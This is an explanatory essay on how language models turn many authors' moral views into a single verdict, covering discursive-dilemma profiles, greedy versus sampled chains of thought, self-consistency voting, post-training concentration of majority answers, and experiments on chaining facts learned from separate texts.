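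People who write about morality could cause the same difficulty. A model could infer someone's view of excuses from their view of promises if people were simply strict or lenient. But if those views are largely unrelated, the model might attribute Ben's view of excuses to anyone who shares his view of promises. The artificial corpus also labelled every equation with its agent, whereas a real model has to infer the author from the text.

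Later experiments fit the idea that models learn general outlooks as well as particular answers. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, trained models on survey answers typical of a given demographic group, and the models' answers to questions outside the training set also moved towards that group's. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, trained models to favour one side of a cultural divide, such as individualism over collectivism. The preference carried over to questions about work and family, topics they had left out of the training set. Neither result shows that the models represent authors, since a model could learn a general value without connecting it to anyone who holds it.

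### What post-training rewards

Much post-training relies on comparisons. A rater sees two complete answers and picks the better one, and training makes answers like the chosen one more probable. The rater's choice doesn't record whether the verdict or the reasons decided it. Suppose Ann, Ben and Cara are the raters, and they compare two answers:

- Condemning: she made a binding promise and had no adequate excuse, so she acted wrongly.
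- Clearing: she made a binding promise but had an adequate excuse, so she did not act wrongly.

| | Choice by verdict | Premises shared with condemning answer | Premises shared with clearing answer | Choice by premises |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | condemning | 2 | 1 | condemning |
| Ben | clearing | 1 | 2 | clearing |
| Cara | clearing | 1 | 0 | condemning |

The clearing answer wins two to one if the raters choose by verdict, but loses to the condemning answer by the same margin if they choose by premises. Cara's choice decides the result, because she agrees with the clearing answer's verdict but with neither of its premises.

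Raters in a hurry will probably look at the verdict first, because it is short and easy to agree or disagree with. Training on their comparisons of whole answers then rewards the verdict directly, and rewards reasons mostly for appearing alongside it. In this example, training would make the model more likely to say that the woman had an adequate excuse, a claim that two of the three raters reject. Developers can counteract this by asking raters to assess the reasoning separately, or by training on written principles. How often raters choose by verdict is an empirical question, and the answer may vary a lot with their instructions.

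Post-training can also turn a modest majority into near-certainty. A common approach is to train a reward model that predicts raters' choices, then adjust the language model to earn high rewards without moving too far from where it started. Dierking and colleagues give the formula for the ideal result:

new probability of an answer ∝ original probability × exp(β × reward)

Here β is the weight training gives to reward relative to staying close to the original model. If the original model gives "no" a probability of two thirds, and two thirds of raters also prefer "no", a standard reward model would give "no" a reward ln 2 (about 0.69) higher than "yes". Each unit of β then doubles the odds of "no", raising its probability to 80% when β is 1, 98.5% when it is 5, and 99.95% when it is 10. At that point sampling and greedy decoding give practically the same answer, and the "yes" given by a third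 of authors almost never appears in the output. If most raters preferred "yes", a large enough β would overturn the original majority.

### How much post-training narrows the answers

Liu and colleagues measured this kind of concentration using opinion questions from American surveys on which two groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, had different majority answers. They trained three models of seven to eight billion parameters on mixtures in which one group's answers made up between 0% and 100% of the examples. Every model first learned to imitate example answers (supervised fine-tuning). They then trained some models further with direct preference optimisation (DPO), GRPO or both. DPO trains on pairs of better and worse answers, while GRPO rewards the better answers in a batch that the model has generated itself.

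When the models answered directly on questions that the training covered, all of these methods made them agree with the group that supplied most of the examples more often than that group's share of the examples would suggest. Fine-tuning alone and sequences that ended in DPO exaggerated the majority most, and sequences that ended in GRPO exaggerated it least. The exaggeration was much smaller when the models reasoned before answering.

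Liu and colleagues found exaggeration in the models' full probabilities as well as under greedy decoding, where some is expected. This fits poorly with the frequency-matching account, because supervised fine-tuning minimises the same penalty as ordinary next-token training and should ideally reproduce the mixture. The result suggests caution about applying the mixture formula to any particular model's output. The setup also leaves out disagreement within each group, because the training data included only the group's majority answer.

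The order of training also mattered. A second round of supervised fine-tuning on a balanced mixture removed an existing preference, but DPO on the same mixture left it mostly in place. DPO undid a strong preference only when a clear majority of the examples came from the other side. A model's answers can therefore still reflect a majority from an earlier stage of training after developers have balanced the data.

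Dierking and colleagues used more extreme training data, with every example favouring the same side of a cultural-value question. Under supervised fine-tuning, the models soon chose that side on nearly all new questions. With further training, they also became worse at taking the other side when told to, and often could no longer identify which of two answers expressed it. In one model, a little training on this second task brought both abilities back to over 90%, while the model mostly kept its trained preference. So training may make the minority view hard to elicit without permanently removing it. Dierking and colleagues don't claim that commercial models, whose training combines many objectives, behave like this.

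*SimBench* (2025) tests how well models with ordinary instruction tuning reproduce the spread of human answers to a question. Tuning improved the results on questions where people largely agree, but the benefit shrank as disagreement grew and vanished at a normalised entropy of around 0.8. (Normalised entropy is 0 when everyone gives the same answer and 1 when every answer is equally common.) On a yes-or-no question, 0.8 corresponds to a split of roughly 76 to 24. The two-to-one split in the promise case has an entropy of 0.92, which is in the range where models did better before tuning. But *SimBench* covers many kinds of question, and its average may not hold for moral ones. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (2025) makes a similar comparison for moral dilemmas by collecting as many verdicts from a model as from people.

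Developers who want to keep the spread of opinion can train for it. Dierking and colleagues propose setting a target for how often each perspective should appear and penalising the model for departing from it. In early tests, this moved the model's answers closer to the target. They also prove that, in the ideal result, the penalty changes only how often each perspective appears, and the mix of answers within each perspective stays the same as under reward training. If a developer set a target of two thirds "not wrong" and one third "wrong" for the promise case, the verdicts could match the population's while every "not wrong" answer gave the same reason.

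## How could reasoning step by step change the verdict?

Even a language model that matched the frequencies in its training text perfectly could give different verdicts on the promise case, depending on how someone asked for them. The calculations that follow are original derivations about an idealised model, not experimental results. They rest on three assumptions:

- Perfect prediction: at every point, the model's probabilities equal the shares of authors who would continue the text in each way.
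- Consistent authors: each author has complete and consistent judgments on p, q and r, and states any of them when the text calls for it. All authors have equal weight.
- An agreed rule: everyone accepts that she acted wrongly exactly when p and q are both true.

Each judgment also counts as a single step with two options, so differences in wording can't split a majority.

### Profile A: one set of opinions, several answers

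In Profile A, 40% of people accept both premises, 30% accept only p (she made a binding promise) and 30% accept only q (she had no adequate excuse). Each premise has 70% support, but only the 40% who accept both think she acted wrongly. These are the ideal model's answers to "Did she act wrongly?"

| How the question is asked | Greedy decoding | Sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict only | no | yes, 40% of the time |
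| Premises and then verdict, in one text | yes | yes, 40% of the time |
| Premises in separate conversations, verdict derived from them | yes | yes, 49% of the time |
| Majority vote over many sampled chains | not applicable | no |

Under sampling, writing out the reasons first makes no difference to how often the model condemns her. It writes that she made a binding promise with probability 0.70. Of the people who accept p, 40 in 70 also accept q, so it then writes that she had no adequate excuse with probability 0.571. The chance of both is 0.70 × 0.571 = 0.40, and every other chain clears her. This is a case of the law of total probability:

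P(yes) = sum over chains of P(chain) × P(yes | chain)

Sampling a chain of thought amounts to picking one person at random and hearing that person's judgments in order. There is a 40% chance that this person condemns her, whether they give their verdict first or last.

Greedy decoding breaks this equality. Since 0.70 and 0.571 are both above one half, the model affirms p, then q, and therefore has to condemn her, even though 60% would clear her. That 60% is outvoted in two steps. First, the 70% who accept p outvote the 30% who reject it, whose opinions have no further influence. Then the 40% who accept both p and q outvote the 30% who accept only p.

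Asking about the premises in separate conversations gives 70% support for each, so greedy decoding again leads to "yes". Under sampling, the chance of two yeses is 0.70 × 0.70 = 49%, which is more than 40% because the two answers can come from different people, such as Ben on the promise and Cara on the excuse. Kang, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation*, describe the same effect in simulated people. If a prompt gives a few traits and two independent runs each add more, the additions will probably clash. Each run has picked out a different subset of the people who fit the prompt, so Kang and colleagues don't regard the clash as an error by the model. They avoid it by adding each new trait to the context before the next question, which turns separate conversations into a single chain.

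When guilt requires every premise, reasoning first can change a greedy "no" into "yes" but never the reverse. Everyone who finds the defendant guilty must accept every premise, so if a majority finds her guilty, a majority also accepts each premise. When any one of several wrongs is enough for guilt, reasoning first can only change a "yes" into "no".

### Voting over many chains

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, proposed replacing the single greedy chain with a vote. They sampled many chains and took the most common final answer, regardless of the reasoning behind it. With 40 chains per problem, this raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM on grade-school mathematics from 56.5% to 74.4%.

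*Revisiting Self-Consistency from Dynamic Distributional Alignment Perspective on Answer Aggregation* (2025) treats such a vote as an estimate of the model's probabilities for each answer, so with enough chains the winner is the answer the model is most likely to give. *Reasoning in Token Economies* (2024) adds that when an answer's probability in a single chain is below one half, its chance of winning a majority falls towards zero as the number of chains grows. In Profile A, "yes" has a 40% chance in one chain. It wins a majority about 32% of the time with five chains, 10% with 41 and 2% with 101. The vote therefore converges on the majority verdict, even though the single greedy chain gives the opposite one.

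This depends on sampling at a temperature of 1, which leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. Sampling at a lower temperature T raises each option's probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results, which favours the more likely option at every step. The table gives the chance of "yes" in Profile A. Its last column applies the same power to whole transcripts (complete sequences of p, q and r) instead of to each step.

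| Temperature | Direct answer | Chain, adjusted at each step | Chain, adjusted as a whole transcript |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| 0.7 | 36% | 46% | 43% |
| 0.5 | 31% | 54% | 47% |
| 0.2 | 12% | 80% | 68% |

Lowering the temperature makes "yes" less likely in a direct answer and more likely after a chain. If the temperature is applied at each step, as in ordinary sampling, most chains end in "yes" below about 0.59. Wang and colleagues sampled two of their models at 0.5 and two at 0.7. They found that accuracy on their benchmarks wasn't very sensitive to such settings, but in Profile A a vote over many chains would give "yes" at 0.5 and "no" at 0.7.

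The last column illustrates a distinction that Arzhantsev, Sakhi and Chopin (2026), in *Self-Consistency via Marginal Sharpening*, draw between two ways of favouring what a model finds probable. For a power α greater than 1, the new probabilities are proportional to:

- P(reasons, answer)^α, if the method favours probable transcripts;
- [sum over reasons of P(reasons, answer)]^α, if it favours probable answers.

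Arzhantsev and colleagues object that the transcript method makes different routes to the same answer compete with one another. In Profile A, the two chains that clear her have a probability of 30% each, so each is less probable than the 40% chain that condemns her, although their combined probability is 60%. Favouring probable answers instead of probable transcripts gives the same figures as the direct-answer column. Arzhantsev and colleagues found that this worked better on mathematics and programming benchmarks, which have correct answers. On a moral question, favouring probable answers amounts to choosing verdict-based aggregation.

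The discursive dilemma reappears among the sampled chains. About 70% of them affirm p and about 70% affirm q, so anyone who tallied the premises instead of the verdicts would conclude that she acted wrongly. A model that reads several chains and combines them could reach either verdict. Zhao, Aggarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The Majority is not always right*, trained such a model because voting fails when the correct answer is in the minority. It reads eight attempted solutions and can combine steps from different ones. On a 2025 mathematics competition it scored 50%, compared with 46% for a majority vote. But its training rewarded it for reaching known correct answers, and a disputed moral case has no known correct answer.

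### Profile B: when most people who accept one premise reject the other

The greedy chain can disagree with premise-based aggregation, even though the two match in Profile A. In Profile B, 30% of people accept both premises, 35% accept only p and 35% accept only q. Each premise therefore has 65% support. If a model is asked about each premise in a separate conversation, greedy decoding makes it affirm both, which leads to "yes".

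In a single chain, the model again starts by affirming p. Only people who accept p could have written this. They make up 65% of the population, and 30% of the population accept both p and q, so the probability of affirming q is now 30/65, or 0.46. Because this is below half, the model writes that she had an adequate excuse and clears her. If the chain starts with q, the model writes that she made no binding promise and clears her for that reason.

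*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (2023) describes a chatbot as refining a distribution of characters as a conversation continues. Premise-based aggregation takes the majority view of the whole population on each premise, whereas a greedy chain takes the majority view on p, then the majority view on q among only those who agree with that first answer.

The two procedures agree when people's views on the premises are independent, because the people who remain then split on the next question in the same proportions as everyone else. With four independent premises at 80% support each, a greedy chain affirms all four and condemns her, although only 41% of people would do so. In Profile B the views are far from independent, since everyone who rejects p accepts q.

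A greedy chain can condemn her even when both procedures clear her, if people who accept one premise are unusually likely to accept the other. In Profile D, 40% accept both premises, 15% accept only p and 45% accept neither. The 60% who reject q also clear her, so premise-based and verdict-based aggregation both give "no". But 55% accept p, and most of them (40 of 55) also accept q, so a greedy chain that starts with p ends in "yes".

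### Profile C: when the order of the premises matters

In Profile C, 30% of people accept both premises, 25% accept only p, 40% accept only q and 5% accept neither. In total, 55% accept p and 70% accept q.

- If the greedy chain starts with p, the model affirms it. Of the people who accept p, 30 in 55 (55%) accept q, so the model affirms q and condemns her.
- If the chain starts with q, the model affirms it. Of the people who accept q, only 30 in 70 (43%) accept p, so the model denies p and clears her.

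Only the order of the premises has changed, and the probability of accepting both doesn't depend on it, because 0.55 × 30/55 and 0.70 × 30/70 both equal 30%. Sampled chains therefore condemn her 30% of the time in either order, as do sampled direct answers. Greedy decoding depends on the order because it picks the most probable option at each step without comparing complete transcripts. The most probable transcript, at 40%, accepts only q, but a greedy chain that starts with p never reaches it.

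Groups of people can have a similar problem. *A Model of Path-Dependence in Decisions over Multiple Propositions* (List, 2004) studies groups that decide linked questions one at a time, with earlier decisions constraining later ones. List's 2002 working paper on the same model gives the example of a three-member government considering spending increases on education, health care and defence. Each increase has the support of two members. All three members oppose a tax rise, but they agree that making all three increases would require one. If they vote on spending first, they commit themselves to a tax rise that none of them wants, but if they vote on tax first, they have to drop whichever spending increase comes last.

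In List's model, a group follows its majority view on each question unless its earlier decisions logically imply an answer, in which case it accepts that answer. For Profile C, with the linking rule accepted from the start, List's model often gives different results from the greedy model.

| Order of questions | Group in List's model | Greedy language model |
|---|---|---|
| p, q, r | promise, no excuse, wrong | promise, no excuse, wrong |
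| q, p, r | no excuse, promise, wrong | no excuse, no promise, not wrong |
| r, p, q | not wrong, promise, excuse | not wrong, no promise, no excuse |
| r, q, p | not wrong, no excuse, no promise | not wrong, no excuse, no promise |

After the group accepts q, it still consults all its members about p, because q doesn't logically settle p. It therefore condemns her whenever it decides both premises before the verdict. In the language model, earlier statements affect later ones through statistical association as well as logic. After the model affirms q, most of the people who could have written the text so far reject p.

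List proves that the order of questions can reverse such a group's answer on some proposition if and only if its majority views are jointly inconsistent. Only the "if" part holds for the greedy model. The model always gives the majority view on the first question, so if order never changed its answers, they would include every majority view. That is impossible when the majority views are inconsistent, because the answers within each chain are consistent. But the verdict may stay the same while other answers change. In Profile B, the model clears her in every order, but it affirms p and denies q if it starts with p, and does the opposite if it starts with q. Order can also change the greedy model's answers when the majority views are consistent, as in Profile D, where the model condemns her if it starts with p and clears her if it starts with q.

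List also points out that whoever sets the order can influence the result, even when nobody's opinions change. A user who asks a language model to consider the promise before the excuse has some of this power, perhaps without knowing it. Gold and List (2004), in *Framing as Path Dependence*, apply List's model to framing effects, in which a person's choice depends on how someone presents a problem. They treat the person as considering a target proposition and several background propositions in sequence.

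When both premises have majorities but the verdict doesn't, a greedy chain that starts with p ends in "yes", condemning her, if more people accept both premises than accept only p. A chain that starts with q does so if more people accept both than accept only q. How common the three patterns are depends on the population. If every possible division of the population into the four combinations counts equally, two thirds of the conflicts behave like Profile A, with "yes" in either premise order. One sixth behave like Profile B, with "no" in either order, and one sixth like Profile C, where the order decides the verdict. Real moral questions needn't follow these proportions, just as they needn't follow the one-in-eight figure for conflicts in general.

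### A verdict first and an explanation afterwards

Many people ask a chatbot for its opinion and only then ask why. In Profile C, the greedy answer is that she did not act wrongly, which is the view of 70% of people. The explanation then has to fit this answer, so it reflects only the people who clear her. They make up 70% of the population:

- 40% accept only q, and clear her because there was no binding promise;
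- 25% accept only p, and clear her because she had an adequate excuse;
- 5% reject both premises.

Of these people, 45 in 70 (64%) deny p and 30 in 70 (43%) deny q. The most probable explanation is therefore that she made no binding promise, though her excuse would have been poor. The model gives this explanation whichever premise it discusses first.

Only 45% of the whole population deny that she made a binding promise. If a user had asked about the promise before the verdict, the model would have answered that she made one. The explanation accurately gives the most common reason among people who clear her, but a reader might easily mistake it for the majority view of the promise.

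Some mismatch of this kind is unavoidable when majority reasons and majority verdicts conflict, because under the agreed rule a consistent explanation for clearing her must deny at least one premise that most people accept. Sampling avoids the problem only over many runs. A model that samples both its verdict and its explanation denies p in 45% of all runs, exactly the share of people who deny it, but each run that clears her still denies a premise with majority support.

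An explanation that comes after the verdict can't have produced it. In an actual model, reasoning that comes first may not produce the verdict either, but that is a separate question about faithfulness.

### How real models could differ

Some of the results above depend on small margins. In Profile A, the greedy chain condemns her because 57% of those who accept p also accept q, so an error of eight percentage points in the model's estimate would reverse the verdict. In Profile C, a five-point error would reverse the verdict of the chain that starts with p.

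Errors of this kind may also depend on the order of the text. In *Probability Consistency in Large Language Models*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2025) prove that a true probability distribution gives a text the same overall probability whatever order its tokens are predicted in. They also trained 27 small models on neuroscience papers with the tokens in forward, backward or scrambled order. The forward and backward models' scores for different texts correlated above 0.99, but the forward models predicted the text slightly better, and their advantage grew with model size. The models trained on scrambled text did much worse. *CONTESTS* (2024) found an inconsistency within individual models: every model tested gave spans of words different joint probabilities depending on the order in which the model estimated them. So even sampled chains might depend on which premise comes first, though neither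 experiment involved moral judgments.

Direct answers and sampled chains also match only if the model has learned which verdicts go with which premises. *Why think step by step?* (Prystawski, Li and Goodman, 2023) shows that predicting an answer directly can be less accurate than predicting it through intermediate steps when the training data rarely contain the question and the answer together. In that case, reasoning can change how often the model condemns her, even under sampling.

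Reasoning step by step can also change the verdict if writers leave out some of their judgments. Suppose that in Profile A everyone who condemns her states both premises, while everyone who clears her mentions only the premise they reject. If a user tells the model to begin by saying whether she made a binding promise, it draws on the 40% who condemn her and the 30% who deny the promise, but not on the 30% who clear her because of her excuse, since they never mention the promise. A sampled chain then ends in "yes" 40 times in 70, or 57% of the time, compared with 40% for a direct answer. The request for reasons changes whose writing the model continues, just as a change in phrasing alters the weights in the mixture formula.

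Post-training takes models further from the ideal. Kang and colleagues compared pretrained models with their instruction-tuned versions on several collections of dialogue. The pretrained models predicted human replies about as well as their own output, while the tuned models predicted their own output very well and human replies much less well. The profile of the original authors may therefore not determine a tuned model's greedy answer.

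Some people may also reject the agreed rule, for example because they think breaking a trivial promise is merely rude. If more than half of the people in Profile A who accept both premises reject the rule, greedy decoding produces a chain in which she made a binding promise, had no adequate excuse and did not act wrongly. This matches the majority on all three questions.

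## What happens when reasons and verdicts are learned from different texts?

The greedy chain in Profile B clears the woman because the ideal model has learned that most people who accept one premise reject the other. It could learn this only from authors who give their views on both premises, and much moral writing addresses only one. An essay on promising may discuss when a casual assurance becomes binding without mentioning excuses, and an advice column may discuss excuses without covering what counts as a promise.

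Prystawski and colleagues explain why writing out intermediate steps can help a model connect things that never appear together in its training text.

### Reasoning through the middle

Call the known fact A, the conclusion C, and whatever connects them B. If A affects C only through B, then:

P(C | A) = sum over B of P(C | B) × P(B | A)

A model can learn both factors on the right without ever seeing A and C in the same text. Suppose some texts show that 70% of people would call "sure, I'll be there" a binding promise. Other texts, which never mention this phrase, show that 80% of people condemn someone for breaking a binding promise and 10% for dropping a looser arrangement. The chance that someone condemns a person who said "sure, I'll be there" and stayed home is then 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.1, or 59%.

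The condition on B is strong in moral cases. If people also care that the friend had already hired a van, whether she promised isn't the only thing that affects their verdict, and the chained estimate will leave out the effect of the van.

Prystawski and colleagues prove a theorem about a chain of variables in which each depends only on the one before. The training text contains only pairs of neighbours. Their idealised model minimises the usual next-token penalty plus a second penalty, which is smallest when the model treats all possibilities as equally likely:

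total penalty = H(training text, model) + H(uniform, model)

Here H is the average penalty the model would receive on text from the named source. For neighbouring variables, the best compromise is a weighted average of the true probability and an even split. For variables that never appear together, only the second penalty applies, so the best direct prediction is an even split, whatever the true probability is.

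Chaining also pulls the estimate towards an even split, because every step is slightly off, but the estimate still reflects part of the true relationship. Suppose each variable matches its neighbour 90% of the time, and the model gives 90% of its weight to the true rate and 10% to an even split. It then estimates each link at 86%. The first and third variables actually match 82% of the time. The chained estimate is 76%, and the direct estimate is 50%.

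The proof further assumes that the conditional probabilities are "doubly stochastic", which ensures that an even split at one step remains even at the next. There is no reason to expect moral premises and verdicts to satisfy this assumption. The theorem also concerns the average over many sampled chains, and a single chain can be far off.

### The experiment

To test the idea in transformers, Prystawski and colleagues generated 100 random networks of 100 yes-or-no variables, in which some variables influence others. They kept the ten networks with the strongest relationships between the pairs they planned to test. In each network, they held out 25 pairs of variables that were related but not directly connected, so that no training sample contained both members of a pair. They trained a separate transformer of about 33 million parameters on a million samples from each network.

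In the local condition, each sample contained only variables close to one another in the network. In the fully observed condition, it contained nearly all of them, apart from one member of each held-out pair. The models then estimated one member of each pair from the other in four ways:

- Direct prediction: the model gives a probability at once.
- Scaffolded generation: the model first fills in the variables that connect the two, which Prystawski and colleagues supplied and which usually numbered one or two.
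- Free generation: the model chooses for itself which variables to write, and stops when it reaches the target.
- Negative scaffolding: the model first fills in irrelevant variables.

After local training, scaffolded and free generation did about equally well, and both had significantly lower error than direct prediction. Generating irrelevant variables didn't help. After fully observed training, free generation had no substantial advantage. In a further control, the samples grouped variables that were neighbours in some other network, and the models failed to learn reliable links that they could chain together.

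Direct prediction was very accurate for related pairs that appeared together in the local samples, with a mean squared error of 0.003 to 0.004. Combining local text with reasoning also needed less training data. Free generation used about 200 million tokens of local text to reach an accuracy that direct prediction matched only after about 650 million tokens of complete samples, with no pairs held out.

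These comparisons average the estimates from ten chains, whereas most chatbot users see one. With one or two chains, reasoning did worse than direct prediction because the estimate depended too much on which intermediate values the model happened to sample.

When direct prediction failed, the models tended to give the target's overall frequency (its marginal probability). The theorem doesn't explain why they did this instead of choosing an even split. The tendency was strongest in the control with the wrong neighbours, where the mean squared difference between direct estimates and marginal probabilities was 0.022 to 0.029. After correct local training, the difference was about 0.115, only slightly less than the 0.134 for scaffolded generation, so the direct answers were far from simply repeating the overall frequency. The members of a held-out pair still shared neighbours in the training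 text, which may have given the models a partial connection between them.

### Later tests

The experiment used artificial variables and small models. Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, ran a similar test on four larger models, including GPT-4o. They fine-tuned the models on invented facts in separate documents, such as "Russ is married to Hay" and "Hay was born in Showing", and asked where Russ's spouse was born. The models mostly answered correctly if they reasoned first, but did no better than chance if they answered directly, even though the training included hundreds of similar questions with direct answers. In a test with one of the models, Llama 3 8B, the accuracy of direct answers rose above chance when the two facts appeared in the same document.

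Models can sometimes combine facts learned from separate texts, though. Balesni and colleagues taught Llama invented facts, such as a fictional person's favourite programming language, then asked questions that combined them with real facts, such as who created that language. Llama answered about 20% of these questions correctly without reasoning. *Towards a Theoretical Understanding of the 'Reversal Curse' via Training Dynamics* (2024) reports that small models that had learned to get from A to B and from B to C could get directly from A to C when the names of connected items shared a token. Moral writing often reuses words like "promise" and "excuse", so models may be able to connect moral texts that seem separate.

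Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, trained small transformers on single facts and on some two-step combinations. The models could then answer a new combination directly only if its second fact had already served as the second step in a trained combination. Longer training did not remove this limit. The lower layers identified the intermediate item correctly, but the upper layers had only learned to output an answer that was already there, and couldn't use the intermediate item to look up a second fact.

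If this carries over to morality, a model can apply a principle directly to a new case when its training text includes examples of that principle applied to other cases. The text surely includes such examples for "Keep your promises". But a principle that philosophers state and hardly anyone applies might not affect a verdict until the model writes the principle down.

Prystawski and Goodman (2025), in *Thinking fast, slow, and everywhere in between in humans and language models*, taught people how adjacent lights in a row of five affected each other, then asked about every pair. Their main hypothesis was that a five-second limit would hurt accuracy most on pairs that people hadn't seen together, but it hurt accuracy slightly more on adjacent pairs. Accuracy fell as the lights got farther apart, as it did in small transformers that worked through the lights one at a time. This fits a process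 that makes some errors at every step, but the study didn't compare the transformers' step-by-step answers with direct answers, so it doesn't test whether reasoning helps.

In *How does Chain of Thought decompose complex tasks?*, Nadgir, Balasubramanian and Chaudhari (2026) offer another explanation of why reasoning helps. They argue that it splits a choice among many answers into several choices among a few, and that it can do harm when there are few possible answers to begin with. On this account, reasoning shouldn't improve a yes-or-no verdict, yet it helped in the 2023 experiment, where the variables also had only two values. The two explanations are compatible, because Nadgir and colleagues assume that the model has equally good training data for the direct answer and for each step, and this assumption doesn't hold when reasons and verdicts are learned from different texts.

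*What Does Chain-of-Thought Contribute at Probe Time?* (2026) found that when models received a ready-made chain of reasoning, most of the benefit came from its words and short phrases, and much less from the order of its steps. Perhaps "binding promise" and "no excuse" make a model more likely to answer "wrong" because these words often appear near condemnation. The model would then give the same verdict in the promise case as one that applied the linking rule, so its verdict wouldn't be evidence that it had applied the rule.

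### Profile B with the premises apart

None of these experiments used moral judgments, so the rest of this section is an inference from them. In Profile B, 30% of people accept both premises, 35% accept only p and 35% accept only q. Suppose the model learns about p from one set of texts and about q from another, and no author states a view on both. Also suppose that each set reflects the whole population's views, and that the model knows the linking rule from general statements of principle.

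The training text then shows that each premise has 65% support, but not how many of the people who accept p also accept q. That share could be anywhere from 46% to 100%, and in Profile B it is 46%. If the model uses the overall frequency instead, it gives q a probability of 65% after p, so the greedy chain affirms both premises and condemns her, whichever premise comes first.

The fallback after local training was far from complete, but even a weak fallback could be enough, because the probability of q after p has to move only about a fifth of the way from 46% to 65% to pass one half. A model that fell back on an even split, like the one in the theorem, would instead be left with a tie.

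The table applies a complete fallback to all four profiles from the previous section.

| Profile | Authors who condemn her | Greedy chain, premises together | Greedy chain, premises apart | Sampled chains that condemn her, premises apart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | yes | yes | 49% |
| B | 30% | no | yes | 42% |
| C | 30% | depends on order | yes | 38.5% |
| D | 40% | depends on order | no | 22% |

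When the premises appear in separate texts, the greedy chain matches premise-based aggregation in every row. It must do so under a complete fallback, because the model takes the whole population's majority view on each premise, as it would in separate conversations. Separation can also make condemnation less likely, as it does in Profile D, where people who accept one premise usually accept the other and separation removes this connection.

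Sampled chains also stop matching the authors' verdicts. In Profile B, 0.65 × 0.65 = 42% of the chains condemn her, although only 30% of authors do.

Even so, 42% is less than half, so a sampled chain is still more likely to end in "no", while the greedy chain ends in "yes". In *When does Chain-of-Thought Help*, Wang, Dong and Lei (2026) exclude this situation from their theory by assuming that taking the most likely option at each step leads to the most likely final answer. That may be reasonable for arithmetic, but it fails here. They also find that reasoning saves the most examples when every step uses the same rule, whereas judging promises and judging excuses are different skills.

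The missing connection between p and q may be recoverable. If the corpus also contains verdicts on this case, 30% of them condemn her. These come from the people who accept both premises, so a careful reader could work out that the probability of q after p is 30/65, or about 46%. Next-token training doesn't guarantee that a model will make this inference. Chaining from p to the verdict and from the verdict to q would give 73%, even further from the truth. The identity fails here because the verdict doesn't capture the whole relationship between the premises. Among people who clear her, everyone who accepts p rejects q.

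### What direct answers fall back on

A model's direct answer depends on which verdicts it has seen. If many authors have judged this case or a very similar one, the model can learn that 70% of them clear her, and so answer "no". If few have, its answer should depend more on how often people condemn acts described in similar words.

This differs slightly from verdict-based aggregation, because a direct answer matches the majority verdict on a new case only if people judge that case much as they judge the cases they write about. People probably write about friends who don't turn up mostly when they are annoyed with them. If 75% of such posts condemn the friend, the direct answer could be "yes", even though most people would clear this particular woman.

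### Verdicts that few authors held

When reasons and verdicts come from different texts, a chain of thought can combine Ben's view of the promise with Cara's view of the excuse and reach a verdict that both reject. If 51% of authors accept each premise, as few as 2% may accept both, and the greedy chain would still condemn her. With three premises, each rejected by a different third of authors, the chain, like the chairperson in List and Pettit's workplace example, could reach a verdict that nobody held.

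Chaining is attractive for factual questions because it combines what different authors know. If one author is right about who Russ married and another is right about where she was born, the combined answer is right too. A moral conclusion is likewise guaranteed only if both premises are true, and majority support doesn't establish that. The finished chain also reads like one person's argument, so a reader can't tell that its premises came from people who disagree with its conclusion.

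## Do current models match people's majority verdicts, their majority reasons, or neither?

No published study appears to have directly tested a language model on cases where people's majority reasons conflict with their majority verdict, so it is unclear which, if either, models would match. The nearest experiments compare models' verdicts and kinds of reasons with people's. Models usually side with the majority when people largely agree, and they rely on people's most common reasons even more heavily than people do.

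Researchers have mostly studied verdicts. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar (2026), in *Beyond Verdicts*, surveyed 69 evaluations of language models' moral competence. All but one tested verdicts, 33 asked the models to justify them, and three quarters compared the models' judgments with a reference standard, such as the answers of crowdworkers or experts. *The Deliberative Illusion* (2026) is closer to List and Pettit's setting because it concerns groups. Several copies of a model discuss an issue, and their majority position usually matches the model's direct answer in 65% to 76% of cases. But the experiment doesn't compare the majority verdict with the majority views on premises.

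### Verdicts on 1,618 dilemmas

The closest evidence comes from *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, in which Russo, Nozza and colleagues compared ten models, mostly from 2024, with users of r/AmITheAsshole. On this Reddit forum, people describe a conflict and commenters judge whether the narrator was in the wrong. GPT-4o-mini rewrote each post to remove the forum's style, and the researchers kept only the 7% of rewrites that the same model never recognised as forum posts. This left 1,618 dilemmas with 51,776 human judgments, an average of 32 per dilemma. Each judgment consists of a verdict (acceptable or unacceptable) and a written rationale.

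Russo and colleagues asked each model about each dilemma as many times as there were human judgments, sampling at a temperature of 1. They then measured the gap between people and model:

gap = |share of people who say "acceptable" − share of the model's answers that say "acceptable"|

The best single models, all from OpenAI, had an average gap of about 0.25. A "council" that took its answers from a mixture of models did slightly better, at 0.22. Telling a model to answer as a commenter of a given age and gender didn't beat the best models, so a lack of demographic variety in the prompts probably isn't the main problem.

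The dilemmas are spread evenly from those that split people 50–50 to those on which everyone agrees, so the majority verdict has about 75% support on average. A model that always gave the majority verdict would therefore have an average gap of about 0.25, but so would one that tossed a coin every time. We can't tell these two models apart from their average gap alone.

When more than 90% of people agreed on a verdict, the models' answers came close to theirs, whereas coin flips would not have. On the most divided dilemmas, the gap between models and people rose to about 0.3 for the council and 0.34 for the OpenAI models. If people split exactly evenly, a gap of 0.34 means that a model gives one of the two verdicts 84% of the time. This fits the tendency of post-training to make a model's answers less varied.

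The models do not always favour the majority's verdict either. At a temperature of 0, a model gives nearly the same answer every time, so one that always sided with the majority would again have a gap of about 0.25. The actual gaps for single models ranged from 0.29 to 0.41. If models sided with the minority no more often on clear dilemmas than on divided ones, the best model did so on at least 8% of dilemmas and the worst on at least 32%. These are rough estimates from the published averages, but they are evidence against assuming that a model's most probable verdict is the majority's.

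### Values in the rationales

To compare reasons, Russo and colleagues used a language model to extract the moral values expressed in every rationale. Automatic clustering and human editing then reduced 3,783 different expressions to 60 values, such as autonomy, honesty and loyalty. Nine of the ten most common values were the same for people and models, but the models mentioned them much more often.

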